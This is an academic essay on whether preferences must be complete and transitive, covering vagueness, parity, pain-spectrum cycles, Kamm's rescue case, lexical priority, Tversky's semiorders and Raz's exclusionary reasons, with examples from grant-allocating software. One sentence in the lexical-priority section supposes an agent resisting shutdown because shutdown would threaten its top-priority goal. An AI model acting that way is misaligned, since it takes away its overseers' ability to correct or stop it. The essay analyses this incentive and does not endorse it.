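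A third explanation is that "better" is vague. It can be indeterminate whether a man is bald, and one more hair may not settle it. Similarly, it may be indeterminate whether the library grant is better than the clinic grant, and another $500 may not settle it. Whether completeness still holds depends on which logic one accepts for vague words. Dorr and colleagues, who favour this explanation, hold that a borderline case of baldness is still either bald or not bald. On their view, completeness is true of the grants, and it is indeterminate only whether the library grant is better, the clinic grant is better or they are equally good. Philosophers who reject the law of excluded middle for vague words will regard completeness itself as indeterminate.

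John Broome argued in 1997 that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument relies on his collapsing principle. In Dorr and colleagues' wording, if y is not better than x, and it is not determinately false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. Suppose that B is incomparable with a range of library grants. The top of that range is presumably vague, so it is indeterminate whether some library grant, perhaps one of $12,000, is better than B. But B is clearly not better than that grant, so by the principle the grant is better than B. The vagueness therefore disappears, and the range would need a perfectly sharp boundary. Since "better" is clearly vague, Broome concludes that there is no such range, only a range in which it is indeterminate which grant is better.

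Erik Carlson replied in 2004 that the collapsing principle is dubious. Dorr and colleagues agree, even though they share Broome's conclusion, and offer a counterexample. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue yet. It is therefore indeterminate whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze, but the original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue. Applied to "heavier," the principle implies that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the same reasoning, it implies that the statue is lighter than the original bronze and the crown together. Together, these conclusions imply that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is false. Without the collapsing principle, Broome has no proof that vagueness excludes incomparability, though vagueness may still be the right explanation of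 many positive results.

Chang argued in 2002 that parity isn't vagueness. When a man is borderline bald, she says, anyone willing to call him bald is equally willing to say that he isn't, and people may settle the matter arbitrarily. In a supposed case of parity, people are inclined to deny that either option is better, and any disagreement about this is substantive. Dorr and colleagues reply with a series of ever larger options like the library and the clinic, each neither better nor worse than its neighbours. Someone impressed by the small improvement test will also be inclined to deny, of any two neighbours, that one is good and the other isn't. But if every such denial is correct, the best option in the series can't be good unless the worst is too. Vague words behave in exactly this way, yet the question of which options are good feels just as substantive as the question of which is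 better. The reply makes it hard to tell parity from vagueness by how a case feels.

The remaining explanation is ignorance. One grant is better, or they are equally good, but the trustees don't know which. Completeness is then true, and the trustees lack information or insight. Their judgements can look the same as if the grants were incommensurable, even though their preferences have no gap. Suppose a trustee thinks that the clinic grant is as valuable as either $6,000 or $14,000 for the library, with equal probability. She can't say whether A is better than B, and she still can't if the library gets another $500. But if she goes by the average, the clinic grant is worth $10,000 for the library, so she is indifferent between A and B and prefers A+ to B. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2021) make a related point in *Consequences of comparability*. Someone who has middling confidence that one option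 is much better, and is sure that the other is at most slightly better, could naturally prefer the first without judging it to be better.

### Hard choices

Tenenbaum (2024), in *The Hardness of the Practical Might*, gives good reasons not to replace the test with a search for choices that people find hard. A choice can be affectively hard, meaning that it calls for regret or sadness, even when the answer is obvious, as when a driver has to run over a raccoon to save a child. It can be volitionally hard because it takes willpower, like pulling off a stuck plaster. It can also be deliberatively hard because it takes a lot of thought. Deciding whether to file a joint tax return may be hard in this way even though one answer is better. Conversely, a lemon tart and an eclair may pass the small improvement test, though hardly anyone agonises over choosing between them.

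Tenenbaum mainly asks why important choices between incommensurable options take so much thought. If neither option is better and nothing else beats them, both seem permissible, so one might expect deliberation to stop. He imagines Mary, an academic who has advised many colleagues about early retirement and has always concluded that retiring and staying on were on a par. When she faces the choice herself, this experience makes her practically certain that the same is true for her, but it would still be bizarre for her to pick an option without thinking about it.

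Tenenbaum argues that none of the usual accounts explains why Mary would keep thinking about her choice. If she knows that her options are roughly equal, or that it is vague which is better, she has no obvious reason to continue. If they are on a par, she already knows that she may choose either. Chang's later work adds that when the reasons given by the options run out, an agent can create new ones by committing to an identity, for example as a landscaper or a tax accountant. But Mary would keep thinking about the same things as before, such as her family and savings, and those reasons have supposedly run out.

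Tenenbaum's own answer is that a rational agent must choose an option for reasons that make it the right choice. Suppose Mary retires early to move to Minnesota and be near her family. If she had read her emails, she would have known that she could move there, keep working and have more money. Retiring for that reason is a mistake, although retiring to write a novel might not be. So even if Mary knows that there are good reasons to retire early, she still has to check whether hers is one of them, and that takes work. Tenenbaum admits that he may not have a conclusive argument for requiring agents to choose for the right reasons that doesn't beg the question. His account also allows some incommensurable choices to be easy. Someone who has to rescue either a grandmother's portrait or a son's yearbook from a fire may simply grab one. So the amount of thought a choice takes is weak evidence of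 whether the options are incommensurable.

### Whether "better" leaves gaps

Dorr and colleagues make a stronger claim than the vagueness explanation requires. They argue that a principle they call Comparability holds for every comparative in English. Under this principle, if two things are each at least as good as themselves, then one of them is at least as good as the other, and the same goes for "tall", "funny" and other such adjectives. The condition that each thing be at least as good, or as tall, as itself excludes nonsensical comparisons, such as whether the Eiffel Tower is taller than the square root of two.

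Part of their case comes from ordinary inferences. People conclude from "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's" that Kyle's paper is better. The inference seems valid, but if the two papers were incomparable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. Nobody reasons this way about a relation that plainly may hold in neither direction, such as concluding that a computer is part of a carburettor because the carburettor is not part of the computer.

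A defender of gaps could say that anyone who uses "as good as" or "better" takes for granted that the items are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences such as "Even if Taylor's paper is better than Kyle's, she will only get an A−." If the speaker were taking comparability for granted, the sentence should sound odd to someone who thinks that one paper is better written and the other more accurate, but it doesn't.

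Their other main argument uses a chain. Imagine library grants that rise from $1,000 to $100,000 in steps of $500. If some clinic grant is incommensurable with both the $10,000 and the $10,500 library grant, then for every other neighbouring pair there should also be a clinic grant that is incommensurable with both. The argument adds a principle they call Strong Monotonicity: if x is good and y is not good, x is better than y. So a good grant is never incommensurable with one that isn't good. Since two neighbouring library grants are both incommensurable with the same clinic grant, either both are good or neither is. It follows that either every library grant in the chain is good or none is.

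One could avoid this conclusion by claiming that the chain breaks exactly where grants start to be good, but the trade-offs between libraries and clinics look the same there as elsewhere. Parallel arguments about "very good" and "extremely good" grants would require more breaks, leaving little room for incommensurability.

The alternative is to reject Strong Monotonicity. *In defense of value incomparability* (Carlson and Risberg 2025) replies to the arguments that start from this principle and defends the possibility of incomparable values. It addresses the chain, so the inference about Taylor's paper needs a separate answer. Wang's two reward models show that one can at least deny the principle without contradiction. Suppose a grant is good if both models rank it above $10,000 for the library, and better than another if both models rank it higher. Then A+ is good and B is not, because one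 model assigns B only $9,000. But A+ isn't better than B, because the other model assigns B $11,000. A weaker principle still holds, namely that anything at least as good as a good grant is good.

Dorr and colleagues would answer that the English words "good" and "better" don't work like this. They find it obvious that a good career is better than one that isn't good, and they ask why anyone should reject this intuition but trust the equally strong one that "better" is transitive. This is awkward for their opponents, because the small improvement test relies on transitivity. But the dispute is about the meaning of ordinary comparatives. Dorr and colleagues accept that people can define relations that leave some pairs unranked, as logicians do when they use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". An engineer who writes X ≽ Y when both reward models rank X at least as high as Y has defined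 such a relation, and facts about English don't determine how to rank the remaining pairs.

### From "better" to preferences

"Prefer" is not the comparative form of another word, so Comparability doesn't apply to it directly. In the companion paper, Dorr and colleagues connect the two by claiming that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it likes X more than Y, and is indifferent if and only if it likes them equally. Since "likes more" is a comparative, they conclude that every agent with some preferences about each of two options either prefers one or is indifferent between them, even if the agent is irrational. They point out that "She likes the vanilla more than the chocolate, but she doesn't prefer it" sounds incoherent, and that in Irish and Finnish the natural way to say that one prefers tea to coffee uses an explicit comparative. On this view, people think they have gaps in their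 preferences because they wrongly assume that they can always tell what they prefer.

This argument does little to support the coherence argument, which requires preferences that govern what an agent does. Dorr and colleagues reject defining preference as a disposition to choose, partly because an agent might be disposed to take A+ over A without being disposed to take A+ over B. If preferences can differ from dispositions to choose in this way, an agent with complete preferences in their sense won't necessarily choose like an expected-utility maximiser.

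They also offer another definition, which keeps the link with choice. An agent prefers X to Y if it is more disposed to choose X than Y, and is indifferent if it is equally disposed to choose either. Suppose the grant software always takes A+ over A, but tosses a coin between A and B and between A+ and B. By this definition, it is indifferent whenever it tosses a coin, so its preferences are complete. But they violate transitivity, because it is indifferent between A+ and B and between B and A, yet prefers A+ to A. The software therefore still has no utility function of the required kind.

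If preferring A to B is just liking A more than B, then preferences must also be transitive, because comparatives are. Nobody, however irrational, could prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, yet most writers on the subject take it for granted that irrational people sometimes do. Dorr and colleagues point this out, and advise anyone who can't believe that all preferences are complete to dispute the claim that preferring is liking more, rather than Comparability.

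## Check whether reasons can rank options in a cycle

Most philosophers think that someone who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X has made a mistake. Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that this may not be a mistake, because X may really be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X. Frances Kamm found a similar-looking pattern in what morality permits. Philosophers describe all of these as failures of transitivity, but the von Neumann–Morgenstern transitivity axiom concerns only the relation "at least as preferred as", which is still transitive in some of these cases.

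### Three relations that can fail to be transitive

A preference cycle violates the transitivity axiom. If an agent strictly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, so the axiom requires X ≽ Z. But in a cycle the agent also strictly prefers Z to X, which rules out X ≽ Z.

"Not worse than" is a different relation from "at least as good as", and incommensurable options can make it intransitive. Suppose that the clinic grant, B, is incommensurable with both library grants, A and A+. Then A is not worse than B, and B is not worse than A+, but A is worse than A+. This doesn't violate the transitivity axiom, which is about "at least as good as". Neither of two incommensurable options is at least as good as the other, so the only two different grants this relation connects are A+ and A, and there is no chain for transitivity to apply to. There is no cycle either, since a cycle takes at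 least three strict rankings and this example has one.

"May permissibly be chosen over" describes what an agent is allowed to do when it has only two options. This relation is also not transitive for the grants, because the trustees may choose A over B and B over A+, but not A over A+. Muñoz, in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation*, gives the same example with tea, coffee and slightly better coffee.

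Carlson points out in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* that these relations are, strictly speaking, "nontransitive". If an intransitive relation holds between A and B and between B and C, it never holds between A and C. He still uses "intransitive" in the looser sense, as nearly everyone does.

### Kamm's rescue and the broken promise

Permissions can also be intransitive for reasons other than incommensurability. In a case from Kamm (1985), which Muñoz retells with slightly different injuries, a woman has promised to meet a friend for lunch. On the way she passes a collapsing building. She could save a man trapped inside, but doing so would crush both her arms. She may break her promise to save him. If she had made no promise, she could also do nothing, since nobody has to give up both arms for a stranger. But she may not skip lunch just to do nothing. So she may choose doing nothing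 over the rescue, and the rescue over lunch, but not doing nothing over lunch.

This is puzzling because the rescue seems to matter more than the lunch. If her own interests can justify refusing the rescue, they should also justify missing the lunch.

Archer (2016), in *Moral Obligation, Self-Interest and The Transitivity Problem*, reports Kamm's own explanation that the three comparisons involve different points of view: the overall good, the agent's personal goals and the minimal standards of morality. None of these dominates the other two, so there is no reason to expect the permissions to be transitive. Archer thinks this respects the intuitions but gives up on any general account of how reasons determine what is permissible.

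His alternative is to give each reason several strengths. A reason's requiring strength is its power to make it wrong to do something else, and its justifying strength is its power to make an act permissible that would otherwise be wrong. An act is permissible if its justifying strength is at least equal to the requiring strength of every alternative. In his version of the case, Archer gives a student nurse's exam a justifying strength of 5 and no requiring strength. Driving an injured woman to hospital has a justifying strength of 10 and a requiring strength of 5, and leaving a neighbour's car alone has 8 for both. The nurse may therefore sit the exam instead of driving the woman to hospital (5 against 5), and may take the car without permission to drive her there (10 against 8), but may not take it to get to the exam (5 against 8). A separate favouring strength determines which act is morally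 better. On that scale the drive comes first, leaving the car second and the exam last, so "better than" stays transitive.

Muñoz objects that this approach fails when a better rescue is available. Suppose the woman could save two people from the building by losing the same two arms. It then seems wrong to save only one, though she may still keep her promise and go to lunch. In a scheme like Archer's, the option of saving two can make saving one wrong only if the requiring strength of saving two exceeds the justifying strength of saving one. But saving one is supposed to have more justifying strength than keeping the promise, so any requiring strength great enough to rule out saving one would also rule out going to lunch.

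Muñoz's own solution uses reasons and prerogatives. A prerogative can justify an act but doesn't count in its favour. An act is permissible unless the reasons for some alternative outweigh the combined reasons and prerogatives for the act. Whether someone has a prerogative for an act depends on the alternative it is compared with. The woman has a prerogative to do nothing rather than carry out the rescue, because she would lose her arms, but she has no prerogative to do nothing rather than go to lunch, because lunch wouldn't hurt her.

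This works if, for example, the reasons have a weight of 10 for saving two, 5 for saving one, 3 for lunch and 1 for doing nothing, and the prerogative to keep her arms has a weight of 10. Doing nothing is permissible against saving one, because 1 + 10 = 11 is more than 5. It is wrong against lunch, because it then has only 1, which is less than 3. Saving one is permissible against lunch, 5 to 3. When saving two becomes possible, doing nothing (11) and lunch (13) are still permissible against it, but saving one is wrong, 5 to 10, because the prerogative adds nothing to its weight.

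The reasons in Kamm's case form an ordinary ranking from 10 down to 1, so an agent that prefers whatever it has more reason to do will have transitive preferences there. Muñoz also shows that taking options away never makes a permissible act wrong, and that the woman always has something she may do. But the permissions violate the principle that if two options are both permissible, a new option must rule out both or neither. Lunch rules out doing nothing but not the rescue, just as A+ rules out A but not B.

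The permissions do allow a cycle. A woman could always do nothing rather than carry out the rescue, always carry out the rescue rather than go to lunch, and always go to lunch rather than do nothing, without doing wrong in any of these choices. An observer who equated preference with choice would record a preference cycle. But this pattern would be odd, and nothing in the case gives her a reason to choose that way. She could also stay within all the permissions by always carrying out the rescue.

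Portmore (2015), in *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, would rather keep justification transitive and give up one of the judgements that conflict with it. In Dale Dorsey's variant of the case, it seems that a man may spend an inheritance on a car instead of saving ten lives, and that he may beat someone up and take the money to save ten lives, but not to buy a car. Portmore thinks one of the first two judgements is false, and which one depends on who the ten are. If they are distant strangers, the man may not commit the assault. He should save a reasonable number of strangers over his life, and if he insists on saving ten more, he should pay for it by taking fewer holidays overseas. If the ten are close relatives, he must save them instead of buying the car.

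This strategy is hard to use on Kamm's original case. Few people would say that the woman must go to lunch and let the man die, and it isn't much easier to say that she must lose her arms for him.

### The spectrum of pains

Rachels and Temkin's examples concern "better than" itself. Nebel (2018) gives a simple version in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*. It starts with a year of excruciating agony. At each step the pain becomes slightly less intense but lasts twice as long. After 25 steps the pain is only as intense as that of a hangnail, but it lasts for more than 33 million years. The table adds made-up intensities, which start at 27 and fall by one point at each step.

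| Experience | Years | Intensity | Years × intensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| E2 | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| E3 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| … | … | … | … |
| E25 | 16.8 million | 3 | 50.3 million |
| E26 | 33.6 million | 2 | 67.1 million |

Two years of almost the same agony seem worse than one, and each later experience seems worse than the one before it. Yet many people judge that the hangnail (E26), however long it lasts, is better than the year of agony (E1). If all these judgements are true, E1 is better than E2, E2 is better than E3, and so on to E26, which is better than E1.

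There would be no cycle if the badness of a pain were its duration times its intensity. The values in the last column increase down the table, so the hangnail would be about 2.5 million times as bad as the agony. Any other formula that gives each experience a single number would also avoid a cycle, though it might reverse a different judgement. A cycle requires duration to count for a lot when we compare neighbouring experiences and for very little when we compare the first with the last. Temkin suggests that value may work like this, with different factors relevant to different comparisons. He claims only that transitivity conflicts with other views that are very hard to give up, not that we should reject transitivity on balance.

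In *Defending transitivity against Zeno's paradox* (2003), Ken Binmore and Alex Voorhoeve compared the argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. The argument assumes that small reductions in intensity eventually get from agony to a hangnail, but they say that if each step covers half of the remaining distance, the pain never becomes that mild. Carlson answers that the argument can specify a minimum size for the steps, which seems no less plausible. Besides, people can probably distinguish only finitely many intensities of pain.

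### Doubts about the judgements

The more serious replies dispute the judgements that make up the cycle. Voorhoeve (2008), in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example to the acyclicity of 'better than'*, attributes them to similarity-based decision-making, a shortcut in which people ignore any dimension on which two options are nearly alike. When people compare neighbouring pains, which are almost equally intense, they go by duration. They switch to intensity when they compare the agony with the hangnail, because the difference in intensity is then enormous. Like some other threshold rules, this one would produce a cycle whichever pains were actually worse. Voorhoeve concludes that the judgements may result from bias and are not a good enough reason to reject acyclicity.

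Other critics distrust the final comparison because nobody can imagine 33 million years of anything. This seems right about the hangnail, but the argument doesn't need such large numbers. In *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, Handfield replaces the extreme claim with a more modest one, that many years of a mosquito bite would be better than a month of torture. He then builds a series between them out of experiences such as food poisoning, flu and a sprained ankle. He thinks the claim about neighbours is the weakest because it has to be true of every pair in the series; a single exception would remove the cycle.

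Nebel argues that cycles have worse consequences than the loss of transitivity. He describes a series of lives that contain both pleasure and pain. The first has about 100 million years of mild pleasure and one year of agony. At each step, the pleasure becomes slightly stronger but lasts half as long, while the pain becomes slightly milder but lasts twice as long. The last life has three years of ecstasy and 33 million years of mild pain. Each life seems worse than the one before. But someone who thinks that the hangnail is better than the agony, and who thinks similarly about pleasure, will probably say that the first life is bad and the last is good. Nebel adds the principle that anything worse than something bad is also bad. If the first life is bad, then so is the second, and so on through the series, which makes the last life bad as well as good. The argument reaches this contradiction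 without assuming transitivity.

A defender of gaps can accept Nebel's principle because, unlike Strong Monotonicity, it holds for Wang's two reward models. So if the argument works, it counts against cycles but not against incommensurability.

In *Spectrum arguments and hypersensitivity*, Pummer (2017) also tries to get rid of the cycle without assuming transitivity. Everyone agrees that a long enough period of torture is worse than two years of it. Pummer then assumes that if some pain is worse than those two years, a slightly milder pain will also be worse than them if it lasts long enough. Repeating this step shows that some period of hangnail pain is worse than two years of torture. The assumption is hard to reject for anyone who thinks that extra duration can make up for a small drop in intensity when two similar pains are compared with each other. It is unclear why duration should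 stop making up for the drop when both pains are compared with something else. Temkin could answer that it does stop if different comparisons involve different factors. The arguments make cycles look much harder to accept, but they don't prove that there are none.

### The self-torturer

Warren Quinn's self-torturer, from 1990, shows how steps too small to feel can produce a cycle. A man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 (off) to 1,000 (agony). Each week he may move up one setting in return for $10,000, but he can never move back down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to take the money. At the end he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to 0. He prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but he also prefers 0 to 1,000. Quinn did not dismiss these preferences as irrational,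 but he thought the man should choose a sensible stopping point in advance and keep to it, even though he would then prefer to go one setting further.

The natural reply is that some of the steps are bad deals. If going from 0 to 1,000 harms the man more than $10 million benefits him, and the harms of the steps add up, then the average step harms him more than $10,000 benefits him. Quinn's defender can deny that the harms add up by arguing that a pain is only as bad as it feels, so a step between settings that feel the same does no harm. But the man can detect some of the steps indirectly. Suppose that setting 40 feels just like 0 and setting 41 doesn't. Then he can feel the difference between 40 and 41 by comparing each with 0, though not by comparing them with each other. The pain spectrum avoids this complication because people can tell each pain in it from the next.

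### Describing the outcomes more finely

One can also keep all the judgements and deny that they form a cycle. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome describes a man called Maurice who prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains. Maurice could reply that staying at home is two different outcomes, depending on which trip he turned down. His ranking is then transitive, with staying at home after turning down Rome first, followed by visiting Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home after turning down mountaineering.

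The triviality objection applies to transitivity too, because the same redescription can remove any cycle of pairwise choices. Each outcome only has to include the alternative that the agent had. Three options can be paired in three ways, which gives six outcomes, such as "X when Y was available" and "X when Z was available". Each of the agent's three preferences then compares two outcomes that appear in neither of the other preferences. Transitivity applies only when two preferences share an outcome, so none of the agent's choices can violate it.

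Broome avoids this result by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice seems to be such a difference, so Maurice's preferences are probably still transitive. A year of agony is presumably no better or worse when the alternative was a hangnail than when it was two years of slightly milder agony, so the pain spectrum still contains a cycle. With this limit, transitivity again rules out some preferences. But nobody can tell whether an agent violates the axiom without first deciding which differences between outcomes matter, and that is a question about value, not about the form of the agent's preferences.

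### Rankings that depend on the menu

A related idea keeps the outcomes the same and changes the ranking. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, considers the view that one option is better than another only relative to a menu, the set of available options. In menus of two, X might be better than Y, Y better than Z, and Z better than X, without any single menu violating transitivity. The menu of all three has its own ranking, which may be transitive, in which case at least one option is no worse than any other.

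Handfield admits that this loses some useful inferences. Someone who has found that apples are better than bananas, and bananas better than carrots, cannot conclude that apples are better than carrots when the menu changes. Apples might even be better than bananas on one menu and worse on another. Muñoz thinks that accepting menu-dependent reasons is a serious drawback and that Kamm's case doesn't require it. To show how strange such reasons can be, he retells a joke about a customer who chooses white wine over red, then switches to red on hearing that there is also beer.

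Even if menu-dependence explains cyclic choices, the von Neumann–Morgenstern representation still fails, because the theorem assumes a single ranking that applies whatever other options are available. An agent that chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X might maximise a different utility function for each menu, but no single function over X, Y and Z will describe all its choices.

### Cycles or gaps

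The pain spectrum and the self-torturer violate transitivity if every judgement in them is correct. The case of A+, A and B violates only completeness. Kamm's case violates neither as long as preferences follow the weight of reasons. Maurice's case violates transitivity only if staying at home counts as the same outcome whichever option he turned down.

Even the pain spectrum may contain gaps rather than a cycle. In his paper on rational choice, Handfield proposes that some neighbours in the series are incommensurable, which would break the chain of "better than". A set of utility functions can model this. Any single function that ranks the hangnail above the agony must somewhere rank an experience above the shorter, more intense one just before it, and the choice of where seems arbitrary. But different functions can do this at different places. An agent that has a preference only when all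 its functions agree can then prefer the hangnail to the agony without preferring the longer pain to the shorter one at any step.

Pummer finds this only slightly less implausible than choosing a single step, because it still implies that a tiny difference in intensity can prevent any amount of extra pain from being worse. That counts against it, but a cycle seems worse, because every option in a cycle is worse than some other option, which leaves an agent trying to choose the best with nothing to choose. Avoiding the cycle this way also leaves the agent without a single utility function, for the same reason as in the library and clinic examples.

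## Work out what ranked levels of reasons do to the axioms

So far the trustees have either weighed the library against the clinic or found that they couldn't. But people also treat some reasons as coming before others. A trustee might refuse to think about the library until the clinic is safe from closure, or might have promised to ignore certain considerations. Neither trustee is simply weighing reasons, and how far each is from maximising expected utility depends on the form the priority takes.

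### Strict lexical priority

The grant agent that puts keeping the clinic open first and money for the library second has a lexical priority. It prefers any gain on the first, however small, to any gain on the second, however large. We can describe each lottery it faces with two numbers: the probability that the clinic stays open and the expected library grant.

Completeness holds because any two such pairs differ on the first number, differ only on the second, or tie. Transitivity also holds. If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, the first number cannot rise from X to Y or from Y to Z. If it falls at either step, X ranks above Z. If it stays the same throughout, the second number cannot rise either, so X ≽ Z. For Independence, suppose the agent mixes X and Y with the same third lottery, giving X and Y a positive probability p. This multiplies each difference between X and Y by p, so no difference changes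 direction or disappears, and the ranking stays the same.

An agent with ranked levels of reasons violates continuity. Let X be an open clinic with $10,500 for the library, Y an open clinic with $10,000, and Z a closed clinic with nothing for the library. The agent ranks them in that order. Continuity requires some probability p below 1 at which the agent prefers the lottery pX + (1−p)Z to Y. But the clinic stays open for certain under Y and only with probability p under the lottery, so the agent prefers Y at every p below 1, even 0.999999.

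No single utility function can reproduce this. If a function makes the step from Z to Y a million times as large as the step from Y to X, an agent that maximises it will still accept the lottery once the risk of closure is less than about one in a million. A larger multiple lowers that threshold but cannot remove it. The lexical agent still maximises utility, but its utility is a vector, as in Hausner's theorem.

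A lexical agent differs from an expected utility maximizer only under risk. If library grants never exceed $100,000, a function that assigns 200,000 points to an open clinic and one point to each library dollar ranks all certain outcomes as the lexical agent does. Lexical priority does little to answer the worry behind the coherence argument. If shutting the agent down would make the clinic more likely to close, the agent has a reason to resist, and no library grant could outweigh that reason.

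### Priority with a threshold

Under strict priority, even a tiny difference on the higher consideration decides the choice, which is unattractive when the scores are unreliable. The psychologist Amos Tversky describes a natural remedy in *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). His example is an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience but knows that IQ tests are imprecise. The employer takes the candidate with the higher IQ only if the scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise takes the more experienced one. Tversky calls this structure a lexicographic semiorder.

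Suppose the foundation's software scores proposals for health benefit, out of 100, and for local support. When it compares two proposals, it picks the one with the higher health score if those scores differ by more than 10, and otherwise the one with more local support. Three proposals have the scores P = (90, 1), Q = (82, 2) and R = (74, 3).

- Between P and Q the health gap is 8, so support decides and Q wins.
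- Between Q and R the gap is again 8, so R wins.
- Between P and R the gap is 16, so health decides and P wins.

The software prefers R to Q, Q to P and P to R. This cycle violates transitivity, but completeness holds because the software can compare every pair. As in the pain spectrum, differences too small to matter at each step add up to a difference that matters a great deal.

The cycle arises because support decides the close cases. Suppose the software used only the health scores and treated gaps of up to 10 as ties. It would be indifferent between P and Q and between Q and R but would prefer P to R, which violates transitivity without creating a cycle. If it had a preferential gap between close scores instead of indifference, its preferences would be transitive but incomplete. So the same caution about small differences can violate either axiom, depending on the agent's attitude to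 options it can't confidently separate.

A designer could also sort the health scores into fixed bands, such as 70–79, 80–89 and 90–99, and use support only to rank options within the same band. This is strict lexical priority again, and it ranks P above Q above R. The drawback is that a score of 90 beats 89 whatever the support, even though 89 and 80 count as equal on health.

Tversky tested whether people choose in cycles of this kind. He made five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Each card showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring chances looked similar. From 18 Harvard undergraduates he selected eight who, in a preliminary session, mostly chose the bigger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles but the better chance when comparing a with e. These eight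 then made each choice 20 times over five weeks. One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight had intransitive majority choices, and for five of them Tversky rejected transitivity at the 5% level.

Widening the gaps between the gambles' chances of winning made the pattern less common, as the threshold explanation predicts. When Tversky tested another 36 students in a single session, 13 showed the pattern with the original gambles and 6 did when he doubled the gaps.

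Tversky selected the eight participants for the pattern, so their results don't show how common it is. Majority choices are also an imperfect guide to preferences, because someone who switches between several transitive rankings across trials can produce a cycle of majorities. A transitive ranking can agree with at most four of the five choices in the participant's cycle, so such switching could produce an average agreement of at most 80%. The participant averaged 82%, which is hardly decisive with 20 trials per pair. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober reconsidered Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences. An engineer can still program the threshold rule whether or not people follow it.

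### Exclusionary reasons

In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975), Joseph Raz described a form of priority that does not rank considerations. In his example, Colin has promised his wife that in every decision about their son's education he will act only for the son's interests. He is now deciding whether to send the boy to a private school, which would give him a good education. But if Colin pays for it, he can't give up his job to write a book, and his example may influence other parents who can barely afford the fees.

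Raz thinks the promise gives Colin an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons, whatever their weight. The promise is not evidence that the private school is good or bad. Raz calls an exclusionary reason second-order because it concerns other reasons, whereas a first-order reason counts for or against an act. A promise also gives one a first-order reason to do what one promised, and Raz calls the combination a protected reason.

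The excluded reasons still count. Heuer, in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, discusses a parent who has made a promise like Colin's. If the best school is expensive and far away, the fees and the commute are still real burdens. Heuer concludes that the parent faces two requirements, to conform to the balance of all first-order reasons and not to be guided by the excluded ones, and that these can favour different schools. Reasons that a promise doesn't exclude can also defeat it. For example, an elderly relative's urgent need for help may justify breaking a promise to meet a friend for lunch.

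Exclusion also differs from lexical priority when there is a tie. A father who put his son's interests lexically first would choose between two equally good schools by their fees. Under Colin's promise, as he worded it, he can't consider the fees even then.

Some made-up scores help show what exclusion does to a ranking.

| Option | Son's interests | Colin's other reasons | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
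| Private school | 6 | −5 | 1 |
| State school | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Teaching at home | 3 | −1 | 2 |

Without the promise, Colin ranks the options by their totals, with the state school first, then teaching at home, then the private school. With the promise, he ranks them by his son's interests, with the private school first, then the state school, then teaching at home. Both rankings are complete and transitive. If he compares lotteries by their expected scores, he maximises expected utility with or without the promise. But no single utility function over these three options fits both rankings, so exclusion makes his ranking depend on context.

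One could restore a single ranking by treating "state school, in breach of a promise" as a separate outcome. Broome's limit on redescription would probably allow this, because a broken promise seems a good reason to prefer one outcome to another. But whether Colin breaks his promise depends on why he acts. He keeps it if he chooses the state school because its music teaching would suit his son, and breaks it if he chooses the same school to save money for his book. The outcome's description would therefore have to include his motive, which an observer can't infer from the choice.

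A narrower promise can produce a cycle. Suppose Colin promised to ignore his other reasons only when comparing private with state schools. The private school then beats the state school, 6 to 4. The totals still decide the other comparisons, so the state school beats teaching at home, 4 to 2, and teaching at home beats the private school, 2 to 1. Transitivity fails because Colin ignores his other reasons in only one of the three comparisons. His actual promise covers every decision about the boy's education, so it doesn't create this cycle.

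### Objections to exclusion

Daniel Whiting denies that there are exclusionary reasons, because he thinks people can't choose which reasons to act for. According to *In Defence of Second-Order Reasons* (Sekine 2026), Whiting assumes that a fact can be a reason to do something only if it is possible to do it for that reason. So if there were second-order reasons, it would have to be possible to act for one reason on the basis of another.

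Whiting imagines that Kelly goes to the pub because she promised to meet Dave there. She deserves credit for this. But if she acts on her promise only because someone will reward her for creditworthy behaviour, she seems to deserve none. Whiting holds that acting for a good reason is enough to earn credit, so he concludes that in the second case Kelly wasn't really acting on her promise.

Sekine replies that acting for a good reason earns credit only if the agent also has the right reason for acting on it. That principle already relies on second-order reasons, so Whiting can't use it to show that they are incoherent. On Sekine's view, people choose acts together with reasons. For a shopkeeper, charging £2 because it is fair is a different option from charging £2 to protect the shop's reputation. This reply seems right about Kelly, who is more naturally described as acting on a promise for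 a bad reason than as not acting on it at all. With software the worry is more practical, because a program may still respond to school fees after an engineer removes them from its inputs, through something correlated with them such as the school's postcode.

Other critics accept the examples but explain them with more familiar tools. Himma (2024) reports in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* that Emran Mian and Stephen Perry take supposed exclusionary reasons to be first-order reasons that outweigh the others. Perry has also described exclusion as the special case in which some reasons get zero weight. *Exclusionary Reasons, Virtuous Motivation, and Legal Authority* relies instead on outweighing and disabling, which it argues fit better with what motivates good people and what they deserve praise for. A disabler stops a fact from being a reason at all, as a threat may do to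 a promise made under duress.

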